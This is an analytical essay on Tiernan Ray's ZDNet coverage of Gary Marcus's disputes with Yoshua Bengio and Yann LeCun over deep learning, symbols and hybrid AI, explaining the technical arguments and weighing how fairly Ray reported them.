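# Tiernan Ray's reporting on Gary Marcus and the deep learning debates

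## Ray, Marcus and the case against relying on deep learning alone

Tiernan Ray is a technology journalist who writes about artificial intelligence for the news site ZDNet. According to the biography *About Tiernan Ray*, he has covered technology and business since 1994 and spent more than a decade as the technology blogger and columnist at Barron's, the American financial weekly. From 2019 on, he repeatedly covered the quarrel between the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the researchers who built modern deep learning, chiefly Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. They disagree about whether deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, can reach general intelligence by itself.

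Marcus studied at MIT under the psychologist Steven Pinker, worked on how children learn language, and taught psychology at New York University. Uber bought his machine-learning firm Geometric Intelligence in 2016, and his publisher's biography for *Rebooting AI* lists him as founder and chief executive of a second firm, Robust.AI. He set out his theory of mind in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). In *Rebooting AI* (2019), he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis made the case against current AI to general readers. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), an essay for the magazine Nautilus, he admits that he is not an algorithm engineer and complains that LeCun used this to deny him the right to criticise.

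### The terms of the dispute

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers on data by adjusting the weights of their connections. A network consists of simple units arranged in layers, with inputs such as pixels or words at one end and answers at the other. Each connection multiplies the signal passing along it by a number, called its weight. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, and training then adjusts the weight slightly to reduce the error. Marcus and Bengio disagreed about what else the term "deep learning" covers when they debated in December 2019.

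Symbol manipulation is computing with explicit variables and rules that apply to any value, as in algebra, logic or ordinary programs. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) breaks it into variables, instances, bindings and operations. In y = x + 2, x is a variable, 3 is an instance, setting x to 3 is a binding, and addition is an operation. A computer can apply this rule to a new number without first being trained on examples.

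A hybrid, or neuro-symbolic, system combines neural networks with symbolic methods. Marcus often points out that some celebrated systems are already hybrids. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, uses neural networks to judge positions but explores moves with a conventional tree search that its programmers wrote.

Innateness is structure built into a mind or machine before it learns anything. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, puts the idea as a function:

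cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate ways of representing information, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. In a true blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero and *a* would be close to zero. At a debate at New York University in October 2017, Marcus proposed ten things that an AI system might need from the start. By his account, LeCun replied that none of them had to be innate.

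The last term is distribution shift, which occurs when a system is given cases unlike those it was trained on. Most of Marcus's argument rests on how systems perform in such cases.

### Copying binary numbers

His favourite illustration is tiny. Give a simple network a few binary numbers and ask it to output the same number it receives. All the training examples are even, so each ends in 0. Marcus gives results of this kind:

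| Input | Seen in training? | A person's answer | The network's typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1010 | Yes | 1010 | 1010 |
| 0110 | No, but even | 0110 | 0110 |
| 0011 | No, and odd | 0011 | 0010 |
| 1001 | No, and odd | 1001 | 1000 |
| 1111 | No, and odd | 1111 | 1110 |

The network handles new even numbers correctly but fails on odd ones. The experiments date from 1997. In *Rethinking eliminative connectionism*, Marcus (1998) argued more generally from them that people can extend universal rules to arbitrary new items, while the popular networks of the time could not.

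The reason lies in the arithmetic of training. Marcus, in *Relations between Variables* (2003), a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind* in its later edition, traces it to the formula for changing a weight. In simplified form, the change after each example is

Δw = η · x · δ

where x is the activity of the input unit, δ is the error signal coming back from the other end of the connection, and η is a small constant that sets the speed of learning. The last input digit is 0 in every training example. So x is 0, the product is 0, and the weights leaving that unit stay wherever they happened to start.

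The network also has a problem at the output end. The correct value for the last output digit is always 0 in training, so the weights feeding that unit learn to produce 0 whatever the input. Training adjusts those weights using only that unit's own error, so learning to copy the first three digits doesn't help the network copy the fourth. Marcus calls the two effects together "training independence". Adding hidden units or layers doesn't help.

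The rule "output equals input" doesn't refer to particular digits or positions, so it works for 1111 as well as for 1010.

The test may seem unfair because one of the network's inputs never switched on during training. Marcus partly addressed this objection in a follow-up, where an extra input told the network either to copy a number or to invert it, turning each 1 into 0 and each 0 into 1. He trained the network to invert all sixteen four-digit binary numbers, which gave it plenty of training on the last digit, and then to copy only even numbers, but it still failed to copy 1111.

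Marcus also grants that the network makes no mathematical mistake. In the training data the probability of a final 1 is exactly zero, and the network extends that pattern. Its answer is wrong only if we want it to generalise as a person would, which we usually do.

### Sharing the weights

*Extrapolation in NLP* (Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues, 2018) reports that many readers ridiculed the task when Marcus revived it in 2018. Mitchell and his colleagues took it seriously and found it surprisingly easy to solve. One of their four solutions just swapped 0s and 1s, so that the inactive input became active. They called this "at best a cheap hack".

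A better solution was convolution, the technique that LeCun had made standard in image recognition. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position, so what it learns about copying the first digits also applies to the last. This is also how an image network can recognise a dog in the top left corner after seeing dogs only in the bottom right. On odd numbers, the plain network's mean squared error was 0.99, and the convolutional network's was about 0.00003.

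Mitchell and Bowers (2021) ran a cleaner comparison in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*. They trained two single-layer networks, which differed only in whether positions shared weights, on the sixteen even numbers from 0 to 30. They then tested both on the sixteen odd ones, averaging over 100 random starts. The ordinary network got 12% of the odd numbers right, presumably through lucky starting weights, while the convolutional network, which shared weights, got 100%.

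Mitchell and Bowers then turned to another result that Marcus has long relied on. In 1999 he and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of invented three-word sentences with the pattern ABA (*ga ti ga*) or ABB (*ga ti ti*). When the infants heard new sentences made entirely of new words, they attended longer to those that broke the familiar pattern, so they had learned something more abstract than the words. Mitchell and Bowers shared weights across words instead of positions, and their network sorted new sentences perfectly, while the same network without sharing scored 45%, about chance. The test had only four sentences, but the mechanism is clear enough that I doubt a longer test would change much.

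Marcus had given his answer before either paper came out. In January 2018 he described convolution as "the prior that has made the field of deep learning work". A prior is an assumption built into a system before it processes any data. In 2020 he again described convolution, LeCun's technique, as an innate prior, and said it showed how much the right built-in structure helps. On this view, the convolutional network copies odd numbers because someone decided in advance that it should treat all positions alike.

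That answer seems right about innateness. Mitchell and Bowers agree that training independence limits ordinary networks, and they had to choose a different kind of weight sharing by hand for each task. The answer gives much less support to the case for symbols. Mitchell and Bowers's network repeats the same weights for every word in its vocabulary and has no variable that could take any word as its value. They describe algebraic rules and shared weights as two ways to meet the requirement that swapping one word for another should not change the verdict on the pattern.

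Marcus could say that shared weights *are* symbol manipulation, carried out in network form. He has always distinguished networks that implement symbolic machinery from networks that do without it, and he objects to the second sort. He also says that symbol manipulation would be defeated if a network succeeded and none of its parts mapped onto variables, bindings and operations. This test is fair in principle, but applying it requires someone to work out what the parts of a large network are doing, so the argument can continue long after the networks start succeeding.

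Mitchell and colleagues report a more radical objection from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who argued that no method extrapolates at all. What looks like extrapolation from one kind of case to another is interpolation, or filling in between known examples, within a representation that makes the two kinds look alike. If he is right, the question is where that representation comes from. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020), a formal analysis, partly supports his view. A broad class of learning algorithms, including ordinary deep networks, cannot extend the idea of "same" to unseen items when each item has its own separate input unit. They partly can when items are coded as patterns across several units.

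### *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*

Marcus revived the copying task in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), the paper that made him the field's best-known critic. He lists ten problems with deep learning and treats several as the copying failure on a larger scale. Networks do well on inputs close to their training data and break down on inputs further from it.

Deep learning needs huge amounts of data, whereas a person can learn a new concept from one sentence. Marcus defines a "schmister" as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21, and readers know at once whether they have one. Deep learning is also shallow and transfers badly. A DeepMind system that played the Atari game Breakout well did poorly when researchers moved the paddle to a different height. Deep learning has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, such as clauses inside clauses, and it has difficulty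 making inferences that go beyond what a text states.

Marcus next complains that networks are opaque, that researchers have trouble giving them knowledge people already have, such as Newton's laws, and that they pick up correlations without distinguishing cause from effect. He adds that they rely on the world staying stable. His example is Google Flu Trends, which predicted flu from web searches quite well until it missed the peak of the 2013 season.

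Marcus's ninth complaint is that deep learning systems' answers can't be fully trusted. He cites an experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added one irrelevant sentence to passages in a reading test and saw average accuracy across sixteen systems fall from 75% to 36%. The tenth complaint, that deep learning is hard to engineer with, follows from the rest, since nobody can guarantee how a component will behave on unfamiliar data.

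These criticisms describe systems as they stood at the end of 2017, and Marcus qualified nine of the ten headings with the words "thus far". He wrote that deep learning lacked any mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition, but today's large language models can apply the definition of a schmister when given it in a prompt. He also asked whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and said that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to answer such questions with deep learning. Chatbots now answer them routinely. His complaints that deep learning is opaque and lacks guarantees have held up better.

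Marcus's conclusion was milder than his reputation suggests. He wanted to keep deep learning as "one tool among many", comparing it to a power screwdriver for people who also need hammers and wrenches. He thought it was excellent for perception and proposed combining it with symbolic systems, which would handle inference and abstraction. Later that year he wrote in Nautilus that "symbols won't cut it on their own, and deep learning won't either."

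Marcus's paper drew strong criticism. Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) reports that Dietterich called the article disappointing and replied that neural machine translation worked better than anything symbolic AI had produced. LeCun judged the paper "mostly wrong" and put the number of Marcus's valuable recommendations at "exactly zero". *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) offers a calmer reading, placing the paper in the line of Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who catalogued the failures of early AI. The comparison is somewhat ironic, because Dreyfus mainly criticized the symbolic approach that Marcus wants to bring back.

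### Ray's review of *Rebooting AI*

Marcus and Davis published their book on 10 September 2019. In it, they argued that machines need common sense and deep understanding, and that statistical analysis of ever larger datasets won't produce AI that people can trust in their homes, cars and doctors' offices.

Ray reviewed the book for ZDNet the same month, under the headline "For a more dangerous age, a delicious skewering of current AI". He praised its attack on the current state of the field. He also discussed the book alongside the work of two other critics, Judea Pearl and Hector Levesque. Pearl, a Turing Award winner, had argued, in Synced's summary, that human-level AI cannot emerge from learning machines that ignore causal relationships. Levesque is a computer scientist known for his work on common-sense reasoning. Ray held that AI needs such critics, and his reason, given in the headline,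 is that the age has become more dangerous.

Ray had published a favorable review of Marcus's book three months before he covered Marcus's debate with Bengio. This was not improper, since a reviewer is supposed to judge the book and Ray did so publicly. Nor does the review commit him to Marcus's solution. A reader can enjoy the criticism of deep learning, and accept all ten charges, without believing that symbols are the answer. Pearl, for example, proposes causal models, which differ from Marcus's variables and rules.

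Still, it gives readers of the later reports something to check. Ray's quotations may be accurate, but their selection could still favor one side. So it matters whether he asks Marcus questions as hard as those he asks LeCun, whether he adopts Marcus's description of the dispute as his own, and whether he includes the replies. An article that described the failure on odd numbers but left out convolution would mislead, even if every quotation were correct.

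## The 2019 debate between Marcus and Bengio

Marcus and Bengio debated for two hours on the evening of 23 December 2019 at Mila, the Montreal research institute Bengio founded. The news agency Pressenza, in announcing the event, described Mila as the world's largest university research group in deep learning. Vincent Boucher, president of Montreal.AI, moderated. Smith (2020), in *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI*, a short report for AIhub, reports that each man gave a brief presentation, then they argued with each other and took questions from the audience.

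Montreal.AI streamed the debate live, and some online viewers treated it like a sport. On the forum of Numenta, a company that models AI on the brain, a watch party host explained in *Let's Watch the Marcus / Bengio AI Debate* how viewers could award points for delivery, science and rebuttal.

Marcus had been attacking deep learning on Twitter for a year, as the education company deeplearning.ai recounts in *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*. When OpenAI showed a robot hand solving a Rubik's Cube in October 2019, for example, Marcus pointed out that Kociemba's algorithm, a conventional symbolic program, had worked out the solution. Others replied that with more training, the robot could have learned to work out the solution too. Marcus later counted the words in OpenAI's paper and found "neural" 13 times but neither "hybrid" nor "symbolic".

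### Marcus's case for hybrids

Marcus argued that "expecting a monolithic architecture to handle abstraction and reasoning is unrealistic", as quoted in *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (2022). Two months after the debate, he gave the full argument in *The Next Decade in AI*, which also reports parts of the exchange.

The argument starts from how ordinary software works. An engineer who designs a microprocessor to shift every bit one place along defines the operation once for all the bits, and it works the first time anyone uses it. A trained network only approximates a function from its examples. Marcus describes a system that had learned to add strings of ones correctly up to 1+1+1+1+1+1 = 6 but failed from seven onwards, a limit nobody would accept in a program loop.

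Marcus admits that symbols have a weakness too, since operations over variables explain nothing about learning. In 1984, the computer scientist Doug Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand in formal logic. It took thousands of person-years, and Marcus concedes that the results haven't been compelling. He therefore wants to combine neural networks that learn with symbols that represent abstractions.

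Marcus also wants more structure built in, especially frameworks for time, space and causality, so that a system wouldn't have to discover that objects still exist when hidden. Bengio resisted this in the debate. By Marcus's account, Bengio was happy to build in convolution because it takes only "three lines of code", but worried about priors that need more than a few bits of information. Marcus answered that more than 90% of the human genome is active in brain development, that genes can specify complex structures compactly, and that modern computers have gigabytes to spare.

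This shows that there is room for rich priors, but not that they are needed. A gene active in the developing brain may only be helping to keep cells alive. Counting the bits also matters in practice because somebody has to supply them, and Cyc shows that this can go badly.

### How Bengio hoped to do without symbols

Bengio accepted much of the diagnosis. He and his colleagues had written earlier in 2019 that current methods "seem weak when they are required to generalize beyond the training distribution". Twelve days before the debate, he gave a keynote on this problem at NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference. TechTalks' *System 2 deep learning* (2019) presents the talk as a set of possible directions towards human-level AI.

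The title, "From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning", borrows its terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *A Survey on Neural-symbolic Learning Systems* (2021) lists Bengio's System 1 as fast, intuitive, unconscious and habitual, and his System 2 as deliberate, logical, sequential and linguistic. Deep learning had mastered the kinds of tasks System 1 handles. Bengio's position in the debate was that "sequential reasoning can be performed while staying in a deep learning framework".

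Most of his proposals depend on attention, a mechanism that his own group had introduced for machine translation in 2014. Attention lets a network choose, case by case, which information to read. Each stored item has a key *k* and a value *v*. The part of the network that wants information sends out a query *q*, and the network calculates a weight for every item:

a_i = exp(q · k_i) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j)

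output = Σ_i a_i · v_i

The weights add up to 1 and are largest where the key fits the query. When one weight is close to 1, the network in effect looks up a name and fetches the value stored under it. Marcus noticed the resemblance and reports that Bengio talked in the debate about passing variables by name, a standard technique in some older programming languages. In the ideal case, the weights depend only on the keys, so the network can pass along a value it has never met before, which is much of what a variable does. But the network has to learn the matching, with no guarantee that it will match correctly in unfamiliar cases.

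In *The Consciousness Prior*, one of the papers that Bengio assigned as reading for the debate, attention picks out a few concepts at a time from a much larger unconscious state, about as many as fit in a sentence. The paper assumes that most knowledge links only a few concepts, so that the probability of a whole situation *S* breaks up into small factors:

P(S) ∝ f₁(S₁) · f₂(S₂) · f₃(S₃) · …

Each factor involves only a few variables. You can know that dropped glasses break without knowing anything about the weather. A factor works like a short rule, except that the network learns it and it can be uncertain.

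Another paper on Bengio's list, *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, divides a network into modules with separate memories. At each step, only the few most relevant modules update, and they exchange information sparingly. Each module is meant to work like a subroutine in a program. If one module has learned how a ball bounces, the network should be able to reuse it when the scene around the ball changes.

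Causal learning was the most ingenious of the proposals. Take altitude (*A*) and temperature (*B*). A model can represent how they vary together in two ways:

P(A, B) = P(A) · P(B | A) = P(B) · P(A | B)

A model that treats altitude as the cause of temperature and one that treats temperature as the cause of altitude fit data from one region equally well. If the data then comes from the plains instead of the mountains, the mix of altitudes changes, but the effect of altitude on temperature stays roughly the same. The first model only has to relearn P(A), the distribution of altitudes, while the second has to relearn both its parts. The model that adapts faster therefore probably has the right causal direction, so distribution shift, which causes ordinary networks to make errors, can provide evidence about cause and effect.

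Marcus said he was "quite sympathetic" to the work on modules and causes but didn't think it would be enough. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) give a technical reason for doubt in *Neurosymbolic AI*. They write that current networks can represent propositional logic, which needs a separate statement for each dog (if Rex is a dog, Rex is mortal; if Fido is a dog, Fido is mortal), but only fragments of first-order logic, which covers every *x* in one statement. Bengio's factors have the same limit unless the network can reuse one factor for any object that fits. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb have spent two decades joining networks to logic, so they have a stake in this argument. They also class Bengio's factor graphs as a form of neural-symbolic integration.

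In the written discussion after the debate, Bengio bet that variants of deep learning would achieve "the form of symbolic-like computation which humans may actually perform", but on a very different basis from classical AI. He expected them to have human limitations, such as managing only a few levels of recursion, but also to cope with uncertainty and avoid classical AI's search problem. If every step of an argument offers *b* options, a chain of *d* steps has b^d possible paths. A program that tries them blindly soon runs out of time, but a network can learn which paths look promising.

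Kahneman's remarks don't give Marcus or Bengio much support. At a conference in February 2020 he said that System 2 "does involve certain manipulation of symbols", which d'Avila Garcez and Lamb took as support for adding a reasoning layer to deep learning. But Bengio's position already allows for symbol-like computation, so the remark doesn't count against him. Kahneman also said that System 1 "certainly knows language", which conflicts with Bengio's clear division between the two systems. By the end of the year he was warning that the two-systems idea had been taken up "more than it should have been".

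### Ray's report of 24 December

ZDNet published Ray's account the next day as "Devil's in the details in Historic AI debate". He reported that Marcus and Bengio agreed on broad goals, such as getting AI to reason, but clashed over terminology and history.

The other accounts mostly agree with Ray's. Smith wrote that the two men agreed on hybrid systems and differed over terminology and the histories of the methods, though the AIhub piece came out two weeks after Ray's and may echo it. The deeplearning.ai account calls the conversation "remarkably civil" and says that both men saw a need for the two camps to work together. It is less reliable on Marcus's views, introducing him as a "standard bearer of logic-based AI" when he had gone to Montreal to argue for combining logic with deep learning.

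Still, Ray's summary of the dispute as "terminology and history" leaves out the most interesting disagreements. Marcus and Bengio disagreed about whether to build in three lines of code or a whole framework for space and time, which is a question of how to design a machine. *Towards Data-and Knowledge-Driven Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey of neuro-symbolic research, also finds agreement "in broad strokes" but locates the dispute in how to represent symbols in deep networks and how to join the two approaches. A reader of Ray's summary alone could conclude that the two men would have agreed if they had settled their vocabulary first, which seems wrong.

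The history matters to Marcus because he thinks his opponents have adopted his position without saying so. In Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, he recalls that LeCun, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, once hoped to banish symbol manipulation, and that their 2015 article in Nature ended with an attack on symbols. His best quotations come from Hinton, who in 2015 compared symbols to the luminiferous aether, the imaginary substance that physicists once thought carried light. They are weaker evidence of Bengio's views, since a researcher could reject hand-written rules in 2015 and, without changing his mind, bet in 2019 that networks would learn to do the same work.

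A year later Ray recapped the evening in an article reposted in the Michael Dukakis Institute's *AI Debate 2*. He called Marcus "a frequent critic of deep learning forms of AI" and Bengio "a leading proponent". Those descriptions are accurate and even-handed, but they present Marcus only as a critic and don't mention his own proposals.

### What counts as deep learning

Bengio argued that deep learning could reach general AI through its own paradigm, and Marcus argued that deep learning alone was not sufficient, according to *Thoughts on AI Debate 2* (2020), by a blogger who watched both this debate and its 2020 sequel. These claims contradict each other only if both men meant the same thing by "deep learning".

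People had been arguing about the term "deep learning" for some time. When Marcus published his critique in January 2018, Synced reported that LeCun suggested he was confusing deep learning with supervised learning, in which a system trains on examples labelled with the right answers. That same month LeCun proposed dropping the phrase. By November, according to the technology site TNW, he was defining it as the gradient-based learning of non-linear functions, which means adjusting a flexible system in small steps that reduce its errors. Related terms were also used loosely. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb complain that Pearl runs machine learning and deep learning together, and that Hinton tends to use "symbolic AI" for expert systems that cannot learn.

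After the Montreal debate, the argument continued online. *The Best Way Forward For AI*, Montreal.AI's page for the event, lists the exchange. On 26 December Marcus published a post-mortem subtitled "The Deep Learning Pivot", and Bengio replied the same day. On 27 December Marcus answered with "A research program is not a set of techniques", and Bengio posted a definition of deep learning. Ray's second article followed on 28 December, and Marcus published "Deep learning, science, engineering, research, and terminology" on 1 January 2020.

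The idea behind the word "pivot" had appeared a year earlier, in December 2018, when Marcus wrote in Nautilus that his own early warning about deep learning dated from 2012 and that "six years later Bengio was pretty much saying the same thing."

If deep learning is a fixed set of techniques, such as layered networks trained by backpropagation on large labelled datasets, then Bengio had conceded that it wasn't enough, since he was proposing to add to it, and Marcus could fairly claim to have said so first. If deep learning is instead an open research programme, in which researchers are committed to learning rich representations in networks but free to change the networks, then attention, modules and causal learning are progress within that programme, and Bengio had conceded nothing.

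Even the narrow definition supports Marcus less than he wanted. Bengio agreed with him about what was wrong but not about how to fix it. A network with learned modules still has no hand-written rules. Attention was in wide use by 2019, so a list of standard techniques drawn up that December would have included it.

The headline of Ray's article, "What's in a name? The 'deep learning' debate", may have been an editor's choice. It borrows a line from Juliet, who argues that a rose would smell as sweet whatever we called it. Her argument suits a quarrel over who deserves credit, but not the question of what deep learning can do, because the answer to that depends on what the term covers.

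By March 2020, Marcus was complaining that Bengio's broad definition had left deep learning with only one commitment, to being neurologically based, according to MIT Technology Review's *A debate between AI experts shows a battle over the technology’s future* (2020). If that is the only commitment, the claim that deep learning can reach human-level intelligence is close to irrefutable, because human brains are made of neurons and already have human-level intelligence. Any machine that worked would count as deep learning, and any failure would just mean that researchers hadn't yet found the right network.

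That is Marcus's paraphrase, however, and Bengio commits himself to more elsewhere. *Deep Learning for AI*, the Turing lecture by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, contrasts a brain-inspired approach, which learns representations from data, with a logic-inspired one, which applies hand-designed rules of inference to hand-designed symbolic expressions. The brain-inspired side would have lost if, after long effort, the only reliable reasoners were those with a hand-written logic engine. Bengio's preference for small priors could also prove wrong if good systems turned out to need a large library of built-in knowledge.

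Like most research programmes, this one can't be refuted all at once, but the bets Bengio made within it can be. He has stood by the main one, saying again in *Deep Learning is Human, Through and Through*, published in Communications of the ACM about ten years after deep learning's 2012 breakthrough, that he saw "ways to get to human-like reasoning with deep learning architectures."

That bet has turned out better than Marcus expected. At NeurIPS in December 2019, he presented an example in which GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time, was given six frogs on a log, with two leaving and three joining, and put the total at seventeen. Today's models get such questions right, and they solve much harder ones by writing out their reasoning step by step. They are neural networks built around attention, with no hand-written theory of objects such as frogs and logs.

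There is also some new evidence for hybrids. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger built a program with no neural network for ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles. It scored 13.33% on the public questions. Combined with the previous year's best purely neural entry, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, and they conclude that the two approaches work better together. That may be so, but combining two solvers that make different mistakes often helps, whether or not either uses symbols.

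Marcus's own test, whether the parts of a successful network map onto symbol manipulation, doesn't settle who was right. He wrote that a network that matched perfectly would be a victory "not only for neural networks but also for symbol-manipulation". Bengio, who expected learned networks to perform symbol-like computation, could claim the same network as proof that he was right. The same problem arises when a chatbot answers an arithmetic question by writing a short program and running it. Marcus can call that a hybrid system, and Bengio can call it a neural network that has learned to use a tool.

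## The 2022 interviews with LeCun and Marcus

Bengio responded to Marcus's criticisms by proposing new kinds of neural network. In 2022 LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, did much the same, and this time Marcus accused LeCun of taking over his ideas while insulting him. Ray interviewed both men. ZDNET published the LeCun interview in September under the headline "Meta's AI guru LeCun: Most of today's AI approaches will never lead to true ...".

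The occasion was LeCun's June 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which described a machine that would learn how the world works mostly by watching it. Ray wrote that the paper's case against most big AI projects was "implied if not articulated", but LeCun argues openly near the end that neither scaling nor reward is enough.

### Why scaling and reward fall short

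LeCun told Ray that networks get better as they get bigger, and that any machine with common sense will be big. But he objected to the belief that intelligence will emerge if engineers split all data into tokens, such as word fragments, and train huge models to predict them. He said such a model might be one component of an intelligent system, but "it's missing essential pieces."

Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from rewards, needs a great many trials because each reward is a single number and carries little information. LeCun points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while a self-driving system may need thousands of trials just to learn that taking a bend too fast is dangerous. The teenager already knows how heavy objects move, mostly from watching them.

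Ray's best question was about money. He said the industry doesn't care whether a car has common sense, because scaling is a crank that "really works". LeCun conceded that fully self-driving cars might arrive without common sense if engineers hard-wired enough special cases. He expected learned systems to replace this hand-engineering eventually, as learned image recognition had replaced hand-designed methods after 2012. Ray's introduction slightly misreports this part. It cites the startup Wayve as an example of people who thought they could just throw data at a network, but in the transcript LeCun lists Wayve among the companies that engineer the special cases by hand.

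### How JEPA works

LeCun's main technical argument concerns prediction. A language model gives a score to every word in its dictionary and turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose E(x, y), the "energy", is low when *y* is a plausible continuation of *x*. The probability of *y* is then

P(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Σ_y′ exp(−E(x, y′))

The sum at the bottom runs over every possible continuation, which means tens of thousands of terms for words and more than 10^24,000 for a single video frame of 100 by 100 grey pixels, each with 256 possible shades. LeCun told Ray that nobody knows how to handle this, and that attempts to train on images the way language models train on text had been "a complete failure". He had backed such methods until about two years earlier.

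Most of the effort of predicting whole frames would be wasted anyway. On a windy day, a self-driving car's cameras record moving leaves and ripples on a pond, and the model would have to predict those too. The car only needs predictions of where other cars, cyclists and a child chasing a ball are going.

LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of the future instead of the future itself. Given a clip *x* of a car approaching a fork in the road, it would predict a summary of *y*, a clip from a few seconds later.

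1. A network called an encoder turns *x* into a list of numbers, s_x, which might record the car's position and speed but leave out the trees.
2. Another encoder turns *y* into a similar summary, s_y.
3. A predictor estimates s_y from s_x. Since *x* doesn't reveal which way the driver will turn, the predictor also receives a hidden, or latent, variable *z*, here 0 for left and 1 for right.
4. The system measures the distance *D* between the predicted summary and the real one, and picks the value of *z* that makes it smallest:

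F(x, y) = min_z D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

Training adjusts the networks to make F low for clips that follow one another. However, if both encoders produced the same constant for every input, every prediction would be perfect even though the system had learned nothing. To prevent this "collapse", training also pushes the encoders to keep as much information about their inputs as they can. It limits how much *z* can carry as well, because a *z* that contained the whole future would make prediction trivial. As a result, the encoders keep what the predictor can predict and drop what it can't, such as the leaves.

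Ray asked whether Claude Shannon's information theory had already solved the problem of measuring information. LeCun replied that Shannon's formula needs the probability of each symbol, which nobody can calculate for video. His group's substitute, VICReg, makes sure that each number in the summary varies and that no two are correlated. LeCun volunteered a case where this fails. The two coordinates of points along a spiral can be uncorrelated even though the distance along the spiral determines both, so VICReg would count two pieces of information instead of one.

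Video generators have since become very good without computing the intractable sum. Many are diffusion models, which learn to move a noisy example a little closer to a clean one, as LeCun explains to the Google executive James Manyika in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*. LeCun's narrower claim, that predicting pixels is a poor way to learn how the world works, is harder to settle.

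### Planning without symbols

LeCun also wanted machines to reason, and he took his method from the engineers who calculated rocket trajectories in the 1950s and 1960s. They had a model *f* that gave the rocket's next state from its present state *s* and a command *a*:

s_(t+1) = f(s_t, a_t)

They also had a cost function, such as the rocket's final distance from a space station. They could start with a sequence of commands, run the model to see how far the rocket would miss, adjust the commands slightly to reduce the miss, and repeat until they had a plan. LeCun calls this process inference rather than learning because the model's weights stay fixed. In his architecture, *f* would be a learned world model, and the commands would be hidden variables for the system to work out.

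LeCun told Ray that he didn't know how to add symbolic reasoning on top of neural networks, and that his own approach might "do the same thing without explicit symbol manipulation". He is less sure in the paper. Small adjustments work when the choices are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, but not when they are discrete, like whether to turn left or right. For discrete choices he allows other kinds of search, including the tree search that Marcus counts as the symbolic half of AlphaGo. He hopes that training will find representations in which these choices become smooth, and he leaves open whether the method can cover all human reasoning.

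### The false claim about Marcus's papers

While dismissing the idea of adding symbols, LeCun called Marcus a psychologist who had "never contributed anything to AI" and had "never written a peer-reviewed paper on AI", though he praised Marcus's experimental psychology. Ray didn't challenge these claims in the conversation and printed them without checking. He also put the first remark in his introduction.

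Marcus emailed ZDNET a list of five peer-reviewed articles, which the site added to the transcript directly below LeCun's words. Two of them, on common-sense reasoning about containers and on the limits of simulation in automated reasoning, appeared in *Artificial Intelligence*, a leading journal in the field. Either is enough to refute LeCun. A second paper on containers, in *Advances in Cognitive Systems*, also counts. The fourth is a survey of common-sense reasoning in *Communications of the ACM*, a general computing magazine. The fifth, the 1998 paper on what neural networks fail to generalise, is also "on AI", as LeCun had put it, though he could have disputed it because it appeared in *Cognitive Psychology*.

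The correction was prompt and easy to find, but it dealt only with the publication record. The introduction still included the remark that Marcus had contributed nothing to AI, with no response to it.

When Ray interviewed Marcus in October, Marcus told him that LeCun must not have checked the claim, and added, "I'm afraid you didn't either." Ray replied, "I apologize for not fact-checking it." Marcus took this well and blamed LeCun's standing, since people tend to believe an authority. According to Marcus, LeCun never apologised publicly.

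### Did LeCun repeat Marcus?

The day after the September interview appeared, Marcus (2022), in *How New are Yann LeCun’s “New” Ideas?*, wrote that LeCun had repeated him, "some almost word for word". He didn't allege plagiarism, and thought LeCun had probably reached his conclusions honestly. His complaint was that LeCun gave him no credit. As evidence, he paired LeCun's statements with his own:

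| Subject | LeCun, September 2022 | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI | Today's approaches "will never lead to true intelligence" | Deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" (2018) |
| Large models | "necessary but not sufficient" | Deep learning is "one tool among many" (2018) |
| Reinforcement learning | It will "never be enough" | It is "misleading" to credit it with inducing concepts (2018) |
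| Common sense | Machines have less than a cat, so "why don't we start there?" | "A second focal point might be on common sense knowledge" |
| Reasoning | AI systems "need to be able to reason" | Deep learning "has little to offer" on common-sense reasoning (2018) |
| The moon | "there's no way this ladder is going to get us there" | "a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon" (2012) |

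The statement about current AI comes from the ZDNET headline, as Marcus acknowledges, not from LeCun. The line about reinforcement learning is Ray's summary, not a quotation from LeCun. It also matches Marcus's point only loosely, since Marcus was denying that a game-playing system had acquired concepts, whereas LeCun was saying that animals learn mostly without rewards.

LeCun and Marcus are close on large models, but Marcus has added "Current Deep learning models" in brackets as the subject of LeCun's remark. LeCun was talking about giant models that predict tokens. He wanted to replace them with a different kind of deep learning, while Marcus wanted to add something else to deep learning. They disagree on reasoning, because LeCun went on to propose a way for neural networks to do it. The paired remarks on common sense show little more than a shared interest. Marcus dates his own remark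 in that pair to 2022, presumably a slip for 2018.

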